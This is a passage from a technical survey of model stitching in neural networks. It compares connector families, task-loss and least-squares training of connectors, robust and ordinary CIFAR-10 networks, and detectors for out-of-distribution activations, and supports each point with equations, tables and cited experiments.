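4. Therefore, the connector has turned the sender's representation into something like the receiver's own, and the two are the same up to a simple map.

The experiments measure the low loss directly. The test with an untrained sender supports the claim that the connector is weak, at least for deep cuts. But no experiment tests whether the later layers need activations like those they were trained on, and the whole argument depends on that premise.

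The toy network that compares two numbers shows how the premise can fail. Its last layer computes $h_1 - h_2$, and one of its two hidden units is always zero. It could never produce the activations $(10, 7)$, but if a connector delivered them, the output would be 3, the same as for $(3, 0)$. If the score counts only whether the sign is right, a connector can get a perfect score by delivering $(1, 0)$ whenever the first number is larger and $(0, 1)$ whenever the second is larger. The sender then needs to contain only one bit, which of the two numbers is larger, whereas the receiver's own hidden layer also encodes the size of the difference.

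Bansal and colleagues partly allow for this. They write that, for a fully connected network with linear connectors, stitching tests whether the sender's representation can be transformed into the receiver's "only in the subspace that is relevant" to a low loss. The activations $(10, 7)$ and $(3, 0)$ agree in the one direction that matters to the output. But if two sets of activations count as alike whenever the later layers produce similar outputs from them, the premise is true by definition, and the conclusion adds nothing to the observation that the hybrid works. If they must be close to each other in the receiver's activation space, the conclusion is interesting, but the premise needs separate evidence. Smith and colleagues later challenged the premise directly by stitching networks that rely on different visual cues.

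Good performance also does not guarantee that networks have similar representations. In *Not all solutions are created equal*, Braun, Grant and Saxe (2025) analysed deep linear networks, which have no nonlinear functions between layers. They proved that networks can be similar in function without being similar in representation. They also proved that neither low generalisation error nor robustness to noise in the input forces a network to have task-specific representations, although robustness to noise in the weights does. If the same is true of real networks, any convergence among their representations must come from something about training, as the conjecture about SGD supposes, and not from success at the task alone.

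The evidence is also narrow for a claim about all successful networks. Bansal and colleagues note that all their results are in vision and that stitching networks of different architectures is tricky. Their senders had the same depth as their receivers, so their results don't explain why Lenc and Vedaldi failed to stitch VGG-16 into ResNet-50. The later platonic representation hypothesis makes an even broader claim, that networks trained on different kinds of data, such as images and text, also converge.

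### Robust and ordinary networks

Adversarially trained networks, which Bansal and colleagues suggested studying in future work, are a good test of how far the claim extends. An adversarial example is an input with a small change, often imperceptible to people, that makes a network misclassify it. Adversarial training searches for such changes and teaches the network to classify the altered inputs correctly. Earlier evidence indicated that these robust networks use different features from ordinary ones. If the two kinds can be stitched together with a low penalty, either that evidence is misleading or a low penalty means less than it seems to.

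Balogh and Jelasity (2023), in *On the Functional Similarity of Robust and Non-Robust Neural Representations*, stitched ResNet-18 networks trained on CIFAR-10. They measured plain accuracy and robust accuracy, the share of test pictures that a network classifies correctly after an automated attack has altered them. The attack could change each colour value by up to 8/255 of its range. Their main ordinary network had a plain accuracy of 90.67% and a robust accuracy of 0%, while one of their robust networks had 84.59% and 56.66%.

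They first trained the connector for plain accuracy, as Bansal and colleagues had. At every cut, whichever network was the sender, the hybrid's plain accuracy fell between those of the intact robust and ordinary networks. The penalty was therefore at most about 6 points with the ordinary network as receiver, and zero or below with the robust one. Robust accuracy, however, was lost after the first few layers when the ordinary network was the sender, and remained only at the last cuts when the robust network was.

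In a sanity check, stitching a robust network to itself with a connector trained for plain accuracy produced a hybrid that was more accurate than the original at almost every layer, but much less robust. The connector had traded robustness for accuracy, so a negative penalty does not always mean that the sender is better than the receiver. This doesn't overturn the results on data and width, which involve ordinary networks, but a negative penalty should be compared with the receiver's penalty when stitched to itself.

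Balogh and Jelasity then trained the connector adversarially. Writing $h = g_{>j} \circ T \circ f_{\le i}$ for the stitched model, they minimised

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[(1-\alpha)\,\ell\big(h(x), y\big) + \alpha \max_{\lVert\delta\rVert_\infty \le \epsilon} \ell\big(h(x+\delta), y\big)\Big]$$

over $T$ alone, where $\delta$ is the change to the picture, $\epsilon$ is its permitted size and $\alpha$ is the weight on altered pictures. The table describes the results for $\alpha = 0.5$.

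| Sender → receiver | Early cuts | Late cuts |
|---|---|---|
| Robust → robust | Plain and robust accuracy kept | Plain and robust accuracy kept |
| Ordinary → robust | Plain accuracy kept, some robustness | Plain accuracy kept, robustness lost |
| Robust → ordinary | Plain accuracy only partly recovered | Plain and robust accuracy kept |
| Ordinary → ordinary | Plain accuracy not recovered | Plain accuracy kept, robustness near zero |

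With $\alpha = 1$, connectors that could not match the two networks sometimes collapsed, and the hybrid put most pictures into a single class. This guarantees 10% robust accuracy when ten classes are equally common, so a connector trained on a task can reduce its loss without aligning the two networks.

So the same two networks are compatible in plain accuracy but, at most cuts, incompatible in robust accuracy. The penalty depends on the loss, and Balogh and Jelasity conclude that similarity between representations is ill-defined without reference to a function. The exception, a robust sender cut late and stitched to an ordinary receiver, led them to examine the late layers. They suggest that both kinds of network have grouped pictures by class by then, so the connector only has to match one set of groups to the other.

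They tested this by stitching across two ten-class tasks. One network classified CIFAR-10's animals and vehicles, and the other classified photographs of house-number digits from the SVHN dataset. When they trained the connector on the sender's task, they could replace the sender's last layers with the other network's and preserve its accuracy. Presumably the connector maps each animal or vehicle class to a digit class, which lets the digit network's last layers tell frogs from lorries. This is strong evidence that a low penalty near the output doesn't show that two networks extract the same information from a picture. Early layers were also interchangeable across tasks when the connector was trained on the receiver's task, which fits the view that early layers are generic. They ran each main experiment three times, and single runs on other architectures and datasets gave similar patterns.

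Athanasiadis, Karmush and Felsberg (2025), in *Grounding Functional Similarity by Invariance-Aware Model Stitching*, compared robust and ordinary networks again, using a stricter test. For each training picture, they start from random noise and adjust it until the sender represents it almost exactly as it represents the picture. They then train the connector on these artificial images, with the receiver's own response to them as the target. If the receiver responds to an artificial image as it does to the original picture, the connector learns the usual mapping; otherwise, it learns one that does badly on ordinary pictures. By this test, robust and ordinary networks were less alike than earlier stitching results had suggested. Nanda, Speicher and colleagues (2022), in *Measuring Representational Robustness of Neural Networks Through Shared Invariances*, had reached a compatible result without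 stitching. They found that networks trained in the same way tended to treat the same inputs as equivalent, and that robust and ordinary networks agreed less.

Robust networks may nevertheless resemble each other more than ordinary networks do. Jones, Springer and colleagues (2022), in *If you've trained one you've trained them all*, argued that CKA overestimates similarity because features often occur together in the same picture. In *A Better Metric of Neural Network Similarity* (2022), Jones gives the example of one network that detects cats' ears and another that detects cats' tails. CKA is high because the two respond to nearly the same photographs. To separate such features, the researchers altered a picture of another class, say a toucan, until a network represented it like a cat. If the network relies on tails, the result is a toucan with a cat's tail, to which the ear detector does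 not respond. Across nine architectures trained on ImageNet, the average CKA was 0.67 on ordinary pictures and much lower on the altered ones. CKA rose as the networks became more robust, and Jones and colleagues concluded that robust networks tend towards a universal set of representations. They also found that robust networks overlap asymmetrically with ordinary ones. According to Balogh and Jelasity, Jones and colleagues stitched only at the layer before the classifier and did not measure robust accuracy.

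The convergence held up only partly when Klabunde, Caspari and Lemmerich (2025) repeated the comparison with four similarity measures and three datasets in *Revisiting the Relation Between Robustness and Universality*. On the full ImageNet, representations became more similar with robustness on all four measures. On a 100-class subset and on CIFAR-10, only a measure based on nearest neighbours rose significantly with robustness when the inputs were unaltered pictures. On altered pictures like those Jones and colleagues used, similarity rose with robustness on every dataset. The networks' predictions did not converge on unaltered pictures, and two highly robust networks agreed on the class less often than two ordinary ones. Klabunde and colleagues traced the disagreement to the final classification layer. Retraining only that layer, with the rest of each network frozen, made the predictions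 more alike.

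## Which connectors are allowed, and how the choice changes the verdict

A stitching penalty depends on the family $\mathcal{S}$ of permitted connectors, because the researcher's choice of family determines in advance which differences between two representations will not count. Changing the family can change the verdict on the same two networks, as changing the loss did for Balogh and Jelasity.

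### What each family ignores

Suppose $\mathcal{S}$ contains all orthogonal maps, and we rotate the sender's representation by a fixed orthogonal matrix $Q$. Every hybrid we can now build has the form $g_{>j} \circ T \circ Q \circ f_{\le i}$. But $TQ$ is itself orthogonal, and as $T$ runs through all the orthogonal maps, so does $TQ$. The rotated sender therefore gives exactly the same set of hybrids as the original, and

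$$\inf_{T \in \mathcal{S}} \mathcal{L}(g_{>j} \circ T \circ Q \circ f_{\le i}) = \inf_{T \in \mathcal{S}} \mathcal{L}(g_{>j} \circ T \circ f_{\le i}).$$

The rotation does not change the penalty. The same argument works for permutations, and for affine maps when $Q$ is any invertible affine map. Bansal and colleagues suggest first deciding which differences should not matter, then choosing the connector family to match. The table lists the usual families, with the number of free parameters each has for a connector from 256 channels to 256.

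| Connector family | The representations count as the same if | Free parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Identity | the activations agree unit by unit | 0 |
| Permutation | the same units appear in another order | 0 (one of 256! orderings) |
| Orthogonal | distances and angles between inputs agree | 32,640 |
| Sparse linear | each receiver unit is a mixture of a few sender units | one per non-zero weight |
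| Linear, rank at most 16 | 16 mixtures of sender units supply all that the receiver needs | 7,936 |
| Affine | each receiver unit is some weighted sum of sender units, plus a constant | 65,792 |
| Two-layer perceptron, 256 hidden units | a small nonlinear network can compute one from the other | 131,584 |

When a connector from any family other than the identity is trained on the task, "the same" also has a looser meaning. The connector then only has to produce activations that the receiver can use, whether or not they resemble the receiver's own.

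Low-rank and sparse connectors restrict the match in different ways. Multiplying a matrix by an invertible one doesn't change its rank, so a low-rank family, like the full linear family, is unaffected by any invertible linear change to the sender. It is stricter only because everything must pass through a few dimensions. Sparse matrices stay sparse if we reorder or rescale the sender's units, but a rotation usually fills in the zeros, so a sparse family is sensitive to how information is spread across units.

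Enlarging the family of connectors cannot raise the ideal penalty, since the larger family contains every connector in the smaller one. *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* proves the corresponding result for a different score. This score is the share of one representation's variance that a map can reconstruct from the other, taking the worse of the two directions. In all 12,459 pairs of layers tested, from 58 vision models, affine maps gave the highest similarity, followed by orthogonal maps with a uniform rescaling, then plain orthogonal maps. In the fully connected networks, CKA closely followed the score for orthogonal maps with rescaling ($R^2 = 0.937$), so although CKA uses no explicit connector, it roughly measures similarity under that family of maps.

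### Two dimensions, where a rotation fails

Let the receiver have two coordinates at the cut, and let its later layers answer "cat" only when both are positive. It represents one photograph of a cat as $(4, 1)$, another as $(1, 4)$, and a lorry as $(4, -1)$. The sender stores the same information differently. Its first coordinate is a fifth of the sum of the receiver's two, and its second is their difference:

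$$v_1 = \frac{u_1 + u_2}{5}, \qquad v_2 = u_1 - u_2.$$

The cats are now at $(1, 3)$ and $(1, -3)$, and the lorry is at $(0.6, 5)$.

The dot product of the two cats is $1 \cdot 1 + 3 \cdot (-3) = -8$, so they lie more than 90 degrees apart. Any two points whose coordinates are all positive have a positive dot product. Orthogonal maps preserve dot products, so no rotation or reflection can put both cats where the receiver recognises cats. Uniform rescaling doesn't help either, because it can't change the sign. A general linear map succeeds at once:

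$$T = \frac{1}{2}\begin{pmatrix} 5 & 1 \\ 5 & -1 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad T\begin{pmatrix} 1 \\ 3 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 4 \\ 1 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad T\begin{pmatrix} 1 \\ -3 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 1 \\ 4 \end{pmatrix},$$

and the lorry lands on $(4, -1)$ as it should.

Both verdicts are correct. The geometry differs, since the angle between the two cats is 62 degrees in the receiver and 143 in the sender. But the sender contains all the information the receiver needs, and one matrix can convert it to the receiver's form.

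### The connector in convolutional networks and transformers

In convolutional networks, Bansal and colleagues use a 1×1 convolution as the connector, which turns the vector of channel values $a(p)$ at each grid position $p$ into $A\,a(p) + b$. The batch normalisation on either side of it subtracts each channel's mean, divides by its standard deviation, then applies a learned scale and shift. All of these numbers are constants after training, so the three steps together still apply one affine map at each position, and the normalisation does not enlarge the family of connectors.

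Bansal and colleagues' token-wise map for the vision transformer is a 768×768 matrix with 589,824 weights. Balogh and Jelasity also apply a single affine map to all positions or tokens. Such a map can't move information between tokens.

The usual argument for affine connectors is that they are small. Athanasiadis and colleagues put the requirement in two parts: the connector must be flexible enough for non-trivial maps, yet the hybrid must have no more capacity than the two half-networks combined. For a sense of scale, take a ResNet-20 at four times its standard width, one of the networks in Csiszárik and colleagues' experiments. Its last stage has 256 channels, so a connector there has

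$$256 \times 256 + 256 = 65{,}792$$

parameters. The whole network has about 4.3 million, which makes the connector about 1.5% of it. One ordinary 3×3 convolution in the same stage has 589,824 weights, nine times as many as the connector.

That comparison makes the connector look too small at deep cuts. If we cut after the last stage, the receiver contributes only its final classifier, which has 2,570 parameters, and the connector is 25 times larger. The number of layers after the cut matters more than the size of the whole network.

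### Shuffled positions and mismatched shapes

Suppose that a convolutional layer has one channel and two positions, which hold the values $(a, b)$, and that the sender stores them in the order $(b, a)$. A 1×1 connector multiplies both values by the same weight $w$ and adds the same constant $c$. To restore the order it would need

$$wb + c = a \quad \text{and} \quad wa + c = b,$$

which forces $w = -1$ and $c = a + b$. But $a + b$ changes from image to image, while $c$ is fixed. A wider filter would not solve the general problem. A nine-by-nine filter can fetch values from up to four positions away, but it uses the same displacements everywhere, so it can undo a shift of the whole grid and not an arbitrary shuffle.

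Shuffling does not change CKA, because CKA depends on the activation matrix $X$ only through $XX^\top$, the inner products between inputs. Shuffling multiplies $X$ by a permutation matrix $P$, and $(XP)(XP)^\top = XX^\top$.

The 1×1 connector gives the more sensible answer whenever the receiver's next layers use the spatial layout, but in some receivers they don't. Csiszárik and colleagues' small ten-layer network, Tiny-10, ends with a 1×1 convolution, an average over all positions and a linear classifier. None of these uses the layout, so shuffling the positions after the seventh layer would not change any prediction.

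When two layers have different numbers of channels, a rectangular matrix handles the difference. Different grid sizes are more awkward because the connector needs a resizing rule, which becomes part of the connector family. Balogh and Jelasity resize each channel's grid like an image before applying the affine map. Csiszárik and colleagues shrink the larger grid by max-pooling, and stitch only from larger grids to smaller ones because they consider it questionable to enlarge a grid without additional information. Max-pooling is nonlinear, so their connector is not strictly affine in these cases. The choice can matter a great deal. In Lenc's thesis, a VGG-16 hybrid worked only when the sender included its last pooling step. *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* avoids the problem by comparing convolutional networks only with convolutional ones and fully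 connected networks only with fully connected ones.

### Which linear maps match two training runs

Csiszárik and colleagues studied both whether two networks match and what kind of map matches them. They trained about 20,000 connectors, mostly between pairs of networks that shared an architecture but differed in their initial weights and the order of their training images. They ran most of the detailed tests on Tiny-10, which is about 86.6% accurate on CIFAR-10. They report relative accuracy, the hybrid's accuracy divided by the intact receiver's.

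With an unrestricted affine map per position, trained on the task, relative accuracy was close to 100% on ResNet-20 at nearly every cut. The worst result was 80%, after the first convolution. This may be because the first convolution compresses each 3×3 patch of three colours, 27 numbers, into 16 channels. Two training runs may keep different 16-dimensional slices of the patch, and a map that acts on one position at a time can't recover what the sender discarded. Relative accuracy rose as the networks became wider, which fits this explanation but doesn't test it.

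Csiszárik and colleagues fitted orthogonal and general linear maps directly to the receiver's activations, and surprisingly, the two reached the same accuracy in the later layers. Two runs therefore seem to differ in those layers mainly by a rotation, as far as this way of fitting can detect. According to earlier work they cite, permutations are not enough.

One set of experiments limited the connector's rank to $k$ by making it a product of two thin matrices, so that every activation vector passed through $k$ numbers. The ranks tested were 4, 8, 16 and full rank. In a 64-channel layer, a rank of 4 leaves a sixteenth of the dimensions. At any given low rank, connectors trained on the task performed better than those fitted by regression to the activations. Regression favours the directions along which the activations vary most, so this result shows that those are not necessarily the directions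 the receiver uses most.

A low rank may reflect the task more than the representation. Just before a ten-class linear classifier, only nine directions can affect the predicted probabilities, since adding the same number to all ten scores doesn't change the probabilities. A connector of rank 9 can therefore do as well there as any other linear connector, however rich the two representations are.

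For sparsity, Csiszárik and colleagues added a penalty on the absolute size of the weights and then set the tiniest ones to zero. In the example they display, the task-trained connector had these relative accuracies:

| Share of weights equal to zero | Relative accuracy |
|---|---|
| 0% | 97.7% |
| 44.9% | 96.1% |
| 83.7% | 91.7% |
| 96.8% | 77.4% |

The last matrix is nearly as sparse as a permutation of 64 units, which has 98.4% zeros, and it still keeps three quarters of the accuracy. (A connector fitted to the activations instead dropped to 11.6% accuracy at a similar sparsity.) Many units seem to have a rough counterpart in the other network, but a good match needs mixtures of units. Csiszárik and colleagues conclude that the relationship is typically "not of a combinatorial nature".

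One experiment tested whether training always leads to an equally good connector by training the same stitch from 50 random starting points and 50 regression solutions. From the third layer of Tiny-10 onwards, the results for a given pair of networks were within a point or two of each other. In the first two layers, some random starts got stuck at less than half of the receiver's accuracy, while the regression starts consistently did well. A single failed run at an early layer is therefore poor evidence that no good connector exists.

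Similar accuracy doesn't mean that the matrices are the same. For pairs of successful connectors $M_1$ and $M_2$, Csiszárik and colleagues also tested the blends

$$M_\lambda = \lambda M_1 + (1 - \lambda) M_2, \qquad 0 \le \lambda \le 1.$$

In most layers, blends of two connectors worked about as well as the originals. In the first three layers they did not, even though both originals were accurate, so there are separate solutions with bad connectors between them. Blending has to work at a cut just before the linear classifier, because the cross-entropy loss there is a convex function of the connector. A blend's loss therefore can't exceed the weighted average of the two originals' losses. Either way, many different matrices work, so it would be risky to treat a large entry in one of them as proof that a particular unit in the sender corresponds to a particular unit in the receiver.

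### When the connector does the work itself

If the connector can be any nonlinear function, every sender that gives different inputs different activations will pass, as Lenc and Vedaldi saw. The practical question is how large a family of connectors can get before this becomes a problem.

The widest filters that Bansal and colleagues tried between two ResNet-18 networks were 9×9. With 256 channels, these have 5.3 million weights, 81 times as many as a 1×1 connector, yet the error hardly changed. This supports the 1×1 result, but it's a weak test of whether a larger connector can make incompatible representations look compatible. Both networks were trained, and the 1×1 connector already matched them almost perfectly, so a larger one had little left to gain. A more telling test would use the wide filters with an untrained sender, for which the 1×1 connector fails at deep cuts.

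McNeely-White and colleagues proved that even an affine connector can do the classification itself at the last cut. Under the same conditions, the product of the receiver's classifier matrix and $T$ can be any matrix of the right shape, so training $T$ on labels turns the stitching test into a linear probe of the sender.

Some scores look high only because the task is easy. Csiszárik and colleagues stitched an ImageNet classifier into a network that predicts 40 yes-or-no attributes of celebrity faces. Relative accuracy was 97.0% even at the worst cut. But always giving the more common answer to each question already achieves 87.6% of the receiver's accuracy, and a connector that ignored the sender could in principle match that with its constant term alone. The worst stitch covered about three quarters of the distance from 87.6% to 100%.

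Recent work with larger models shows how much a connector can add to accuracy. In *Revisiting Model Stitching In the Foundation Model Era*, Mai, Zhang and colleagues (2026) joined large pretrained vision transformers, including DINOv2, trained on pictures alone, and SigLIP2, trained on pictures with text. Their connector was a two-layer perceptron, trained first to reproduce the receiver's final features and then on the labels. On a dataset of satellite images, a linear classifier on the intact SigLIP2 was 53.5% accurate. Stitching DINOv2 into SigLIP2 after layer 22 of 24 gave 71.8%, which would be a penalty of −18.3 percentage points.

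Most of that gain does not come from DINOv2. As a control, Mai and colleagues stitched SigLIP2 to itself with the same connector, trained in the same way, and accuracy was 68.9%. Only the remaining 2.9 points can come from combining the two models. The intact receiver is a misleading baseline when the networks were not trained on the task that the connector learns, because the connector itself adapts to the task.

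### When the connector is too weak

Mai and colleagues also compared connector families. With DINOv2 as sender and SigLIP2 as receiver, cut after layer 2, a linear connector scored 26.1% and the perceptron 51.7%. These are 49% and 97% of the intact SigLIP2's score, so the early layers of the two models look incompatible with a linear connector but nearly interchangeable with a perceptron. In the opposite direction the gap was much smaller, with 50.3% for the linear connector and 53.8% for the perceptron. After layer 22, the two families differed by about two points or less in either direction.

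If linear connectors fail at layer 2, the relationship may be nonlinear, or training may not have found the best linear map. The perceptron's success is also ambiguous, because a nonlinear connector may have learned part of the task itself. Controls help with both problems if we run them separately for each connector family. An untrained sender and a self-stitch show how much a connector of that size can achieve alone, and a self-stitch that does worse than the intact network shows that training failed. For example, Mai and colleagues' self-stitch of DINOv2 at layer 6 reached 41.5% accuracy against 46.7% for the intact model, although a connector that copied its input would have done no worse than the intact model.

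More capacity did not always help. Mai and colleagues' third connector was the sender's own next layer with LoRA, a method that adds small trainable low-rank updates to frozen weight matrices. It was the only one of the three that could pass information between tokens, and they call it the most expressive, but it usually did worse than the perceptron. After layer 22, with SigLIP2 as the sender, it reached 65.0%, while the perceptron reached 72.2%. They suggest that an imperfect match may help a hybrid by leaving room for the two models' strengths to combine. A simpler explanation may be that a transformer layer only adds to the residual stream, so most of the stream passes through in the sender's coordinates, and a low-rank update can't easily rotate all of it into the receiver's.

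## Training the connector: task loss or matching activations

A connector can be trained either to make the hybrid give the right answers or to match the activations that the receiver's own early layers produce. In their experiments with upside-down photographs, Lenc and Vedaldi found that the map that classified best was not the one that came closest to the target activations. Later researchers found the same between separate networks, and the gap is large enough to change what a low stitching penalty means.

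### The two objectives

Task-loss matching, which Lenc and Vedaldi used, trains the connector by gradient descent on the hybrid's own loss:

$$\min_{T \in \mathcal{S}} \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\ell\big(g_{>j}(T(f_{\le i}(x))),\, y\big)\Big].$$

The error signal travels back through the receiver's frozen later layers to $T$. The target $y$ can be the correct label, as in Bansal and colleagues' experiments, or the probabilities that the intact receiver assigns to the classes. Using the probabilities teaches the connector to reproduce the receiver's mistakes as well as its correct answers. Csiszárik and colleagues tried both targets and found very highly correlated results. Athanasiadis and colleagues later found that the two targets can behave differently, particularly in their invariance-aware version of the test.

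Direct matching uses neither the labels nor the receiver's later layers:

$$\min_{T \in \mathcal{S}} \; \mathbb{E}_{x}\Big[\big\lVert T(f_{\le i}(x)) - g_{\le j}(x) \big\rVert^2\Big].$$

For affine connectors this is a least-squares problem with an exact solution. Put the sender's activations in a matrix $A$, with one row per input, one column per unit and an extra column of ones for the constant term. Put the receiver's activations for the same inputs in a matrix $B$. The best connector matrix is then

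$$M = A^{+}B,$$

where $A^{+}$ is the Moore–Penrose pseudoinverse of $A$. When the columns of $A$ are linearly independent, it equals $(A^\top A)^{-1}A^\top$. This method has no starting point or learning rate to get wrong. It also needs few inputs, because each grid position or token supplies a row of its own. Balogh and Jelasity used 100 pictures. Their vision transformer, ViT-Ti, has 65 tokens per picture and 192 numbers per token, so 100 pictures give 6,500 rows for fitting the 193 weights behind each output coordinate.

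The toy receiver that computes $h_1 - h_2$ shows how differently the two objectives penalize errors. If the receiver's own activations are $(3, 0)$ and the connector delivers $(10, 7)$, the output is still 3 and the task loss does not change, but the squared distance is 98. If the receiver's own activations are $(0.5, 0)$ and the connector delivers $(0, 0.5)$, the output has the wrong sign, but the squared distance is only 0.5. Direct matching therefore penalizes the harmless error nearly 200 times as much as the one that gives the output the wrong sign.

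### How far apart the two come out

Csiszárik and colleagues compared the two objectives on pairs of separately trained networks. On ResNet-20, task-loss matching worked at nearly every cut, while direct matching did clearly worse and collapsed at several. Direct matching still did fairly well in the middle of ResNet-20 and at almost every layer of Tiny-10.

The gap widens when the networks learned different tasks. Between two Inception networks trained on the same celebrity-face attributes, direct matching gave at least 98.7% relative accuracy at every layer, and task-loss matching at least 99.8%. With an ImageNet classifier as the sender, direct matching gave 93.5–97.7% and task-loss matching 97.0–99.8%. Always choosing the more common answer for each attribute would give 87.6%. At the layer where the two objectives differed most, direct matching covered about 47% of the distance from that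 baseline to 100%, and task-loss matching about 87%.

Csiszárik and colleagues also started a connector from the least-squares solution at the third layer of Tiny-10, then trained it on the task loss. The hybrid's predictions improved, while the connector's output fitted the receiver's activations less and less well. The fit had to get worse, since training began at the best possible one, but the improvement in predictions shows that the best-fitting connector was not the best one for the task. CKA also tended to fall, with large differences between runs.

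They then tested how far the activations could drift without lowering accuracy. They stitched a ResNet to itself, started the connector at the identity, and penalized the CKA between the connector's output and the receiver's own activations. CKA dropped below 0.7 while accuracy stayed essentially the same. For comparison, ordinary stitches between separately trained ResNets had an average CKA of 0.92.

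Direct matching can do better if it focuses on the activations that matter, but these are hard to identify in advance. Csiszárik and colleagues found no consistent gain from weighting each error by how strongly the receiver's output responds to that activation, but weighting large activations more heavily improved accuracy significantly on Tiny-10.

### Late layers stitched into early ones

Bansal and colleagues had stitched only corresponding layers of networks with the same design. In *Model Stitching*, Hernandez, Dangovski and colleagues (2023) also stitched different layers and networks with different designs. They trained 16 small ResNets on CIFAR-10, covering every combination of one or two residual blocks in each of four stages, which gave networks of ten to eighteen layers. For each of the 256 ordered pairs of networks, they stitched every block of the sender into every block of the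 receiver, training each connector on the task loss. Where the activation grids differed in size, the connector shrank the sender's grid with a strided convolution or enlarged it by copying values.

They expected each sender layer to match one receiver layer and perhaps its neighbours. If the sender has $I$ blocks and the receiver $J$, this would give a diagonal band of high accuracy around $i/I = j/J$. Instead, accuracy was high, near 90%, wherever

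$$\frac{j}{J} \le \frac{i}{I}.$$

A late layer of the sender could feed almost any earlier layer of the receiver, however far apart they were. Stitching an early layer into a late one did not work. The same pattern appeared between ResNet-18 and ResNet-34. Lenc and Vedaldi had seen a milder form of this in AlexNet, whose fifth layer could feed the layers after the second with a modest drop in performance.

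With an untrained sender or receiver, accuracy was low at almost every cut, so the connectors were not simply learning the task by themselves. The exceptions were cuts near the input for an untrained sender and near the output for an untrained receiver, where the untrained part is too small to reduce accuracy much.

Hernandez and colleagues considered two explanations. One was that late layers might keep much of the picture's detail, or might keep only the class, with the connector needing to pass on nothing else. The other, which they called the "hacking" hypothesis, was that the connector might produce activations that the receiver would never produce itself but that its later layers still classify correctly.

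To test this, they trained a second set of connectors to minimise the distance to the receiver's activations. If the task-trained connectors were hacking the receiver, their outputs should be many orders of magnitude further from those activations than the second set's. In three of the four groups of stitches they tabulated, the average distance was less than three times as large, and in the fourth it was about a thousand times as large. They did not think this was enough to conclude that the connectors were hacking the receiver. They also stitched each layer into the receiver's first layer, so that the connector's output was a picture, and found only that pictures from deeper layers had less detail.

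The distance-trained connectors still had low accuracy after thirty epochs, while the task-trained ones got near 90% in four. Hernandez and colleagues suggest that only a few directions in the activations matter to the task, and that training on distance doesn't single those directions out. Poor optimisation may also have contributed, because they trained these connectors by gradient descent. Csiszárik and colleagues instead computed the exact solution and found that it worked at many cuts.

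### Two sanity checks

Balogh and Jelasity tested whether task-loss matching meets two simple requirements. The first, from Kornblith and colleagues, is that if two networks are built identically but initialised differently, layer 3 of one should be most similar to layer 3 of the other. The second is that within a single network, layer 3 should be most similar to itself.

The single-network check used self-stitching on every pair of blocks. Stitching block 8 in place of block 1 sends the image through all eight blocks, then the connector, then blocks 2 to 8 again. Stitching block 1 in place of block 8 skips the blocks between them.

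The experiment used ten ResNet-18 networks and ten ViT-Ti networks, trained on CIFAR-10 or similar synthetic images. The ResNets averaged 93.6% accuracy and the ViTs 88.9%. Task-loss matching started each connector from the direct-matching solution and trained it for 30 epochs. The table shows how often each method ranked the correct layer as the most similar. Direct matching appears twice because it can be scored by the accuracy of the hybrid or by the remaining distance between the activations.

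| Method | Same network, ResNet-18 | Same network, ViT-Ti | Different networks, ResNet-18 | Different networks, ViT-Ti |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task-loss matching | 63.75% | 24.17% | 35.28% | 10.00% |
| Direct matching, by accuracy | 100% | 100% | 66.39% | 11.85% |
| Direct matching, by distance | 100% | 100% | 92.50% | 25.19% |
| Linear CKA | 100% | 100% | 96.11% | 34.81% |
| Guessing | 12.5% | 8.3% | 12.5% | 8.3% |

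The same-network columns are the strongest evidence against task-loss matching. It failed to match 29 of the 80 ResNet blocks and 91 of the 120 transformer blocks to themselves, even though training started from a connector that reproduced the network exactly. Direct matching scored 100%, but this is weak evidence for it, because a layer's least-squares fit to itself has zero error and so the method can't do badly on this check.

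In ResNet-18, every block from the seventh on could feed every block with a relative accuracy of 0.99 or 1.00, so small differences between near-perfect scores decide which layer ranks as most similar. The task-loss failures therefore show that the score can't separate these layers, which is a serious defect in a measure of similarity. They don't show that some other layer is much more similar to a block than the block itself.

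### Activations the receiver never produces

To find out why distant layers scored so well, Balogh and Jelasity tested the hacking hypothesis with a more sensitive method than average distance. For each layer they stitched into, they trained a separate detector for out-of-distribution activations, which are unlike those the receiver produces on its own inputs.

Each detector was a full classifier that took the layer's activations as its input. In the first stage, it learned to name the class of the picture from the receiver's genuine activations. In the second, it learned to separate activations that came from ordinary pictures from activations that came from a large set of unrelated ones. The separation uses an energy score,

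$$E(a) = -\log \sum_{c} e^{z_c(a)},$$

where $z_c(a)$ is the detector's score for class $c$ on the activations $a$. The energy is low when at least one class scores high. Training pushed the energy of familiar activations below −25 and that of unfamiliar ones above −7. Balogh and Jelasity had first tried detectors with only as many layers as the receiver has after the cut, but these were very poor at spotting unfamiliar activations in deep layers.

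They then gave the detectors the connector's output on ordinary test pictures. The result is the AUROC, the probability that a random stitched activation has a higher energy than a random genuine one. At 0.5 the detector can't tell them apart, and at 1 it always can. The table gives some results for task-loss matching within a single ResNet-18.

| Sender block → receiver block | Relative accuracy | AUROC |
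|---|---|---|
| 1 → 1 | 1.00 | 0.55 |
| 2 → 1 | 1.00 | 0.53 |
| 3 → 1 | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| 8 → 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 1 → 8 | 0.40 | 0.98 |
| 6 → 6 | 1.00 | 0.89 |
| 8 → 7 | 1.00 | 0.10 |

When block 8 feeds the layers after block 1, the hybrid is as accurate as the intact network, but the detector distinguishes its activations from genuine ones every time. Inferring similar representations from a low penalty assumes that the receiver's later layers work well only on activations like those they normally receive, which is false for this network.

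Task-loss training fails even when the connector starts out matching the activations. The stitch from block 6 to itself began at the identity, but training moved it to activations that the detector could usually recognise as foreign. This often happened at corresponding layers in vision transformers, and towards the end of the network in ResNets. In early ResNet layers, however, stitching corresponding layers produced activations that looked genuine, both within a network and between networks, so this objection doesn't undermine Bansal and colleagues' evidence from early ResNet cuts.

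The odd 0.10 in the last row means that the stitched activations usually had lower energy than the genuine ones, so the detector could separate the two, but in the opposite direction. This may be because a connector trained on labels exaggerates the features that mark a class, which would make the detector's class scores higher than on real activations.

Direct matching, by contrast, gave high accuracy only when the detector classified the activations as genuine. Block 1 could take input from blocks 1 and 2, which have the same grid size, without foreign activations, but not from the other blocks. Balogh and Jelasity therefore tested whether resizing the grids had caused the problem by building a ResNet without pooling, so that every layer had the same grid size. Distant layers still stitched well under the task loss, but their activations were still foreign.

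*Model Alignment Search* (2025) points out that a connector trained on behaviour may also use directions in the sender's activations that have no effect on the sender's own behaviour. A successful stitch then needs only a small set of activations that suffice for the task, and the two networks may still do that task in different ways.

### How much the case against task loss proves

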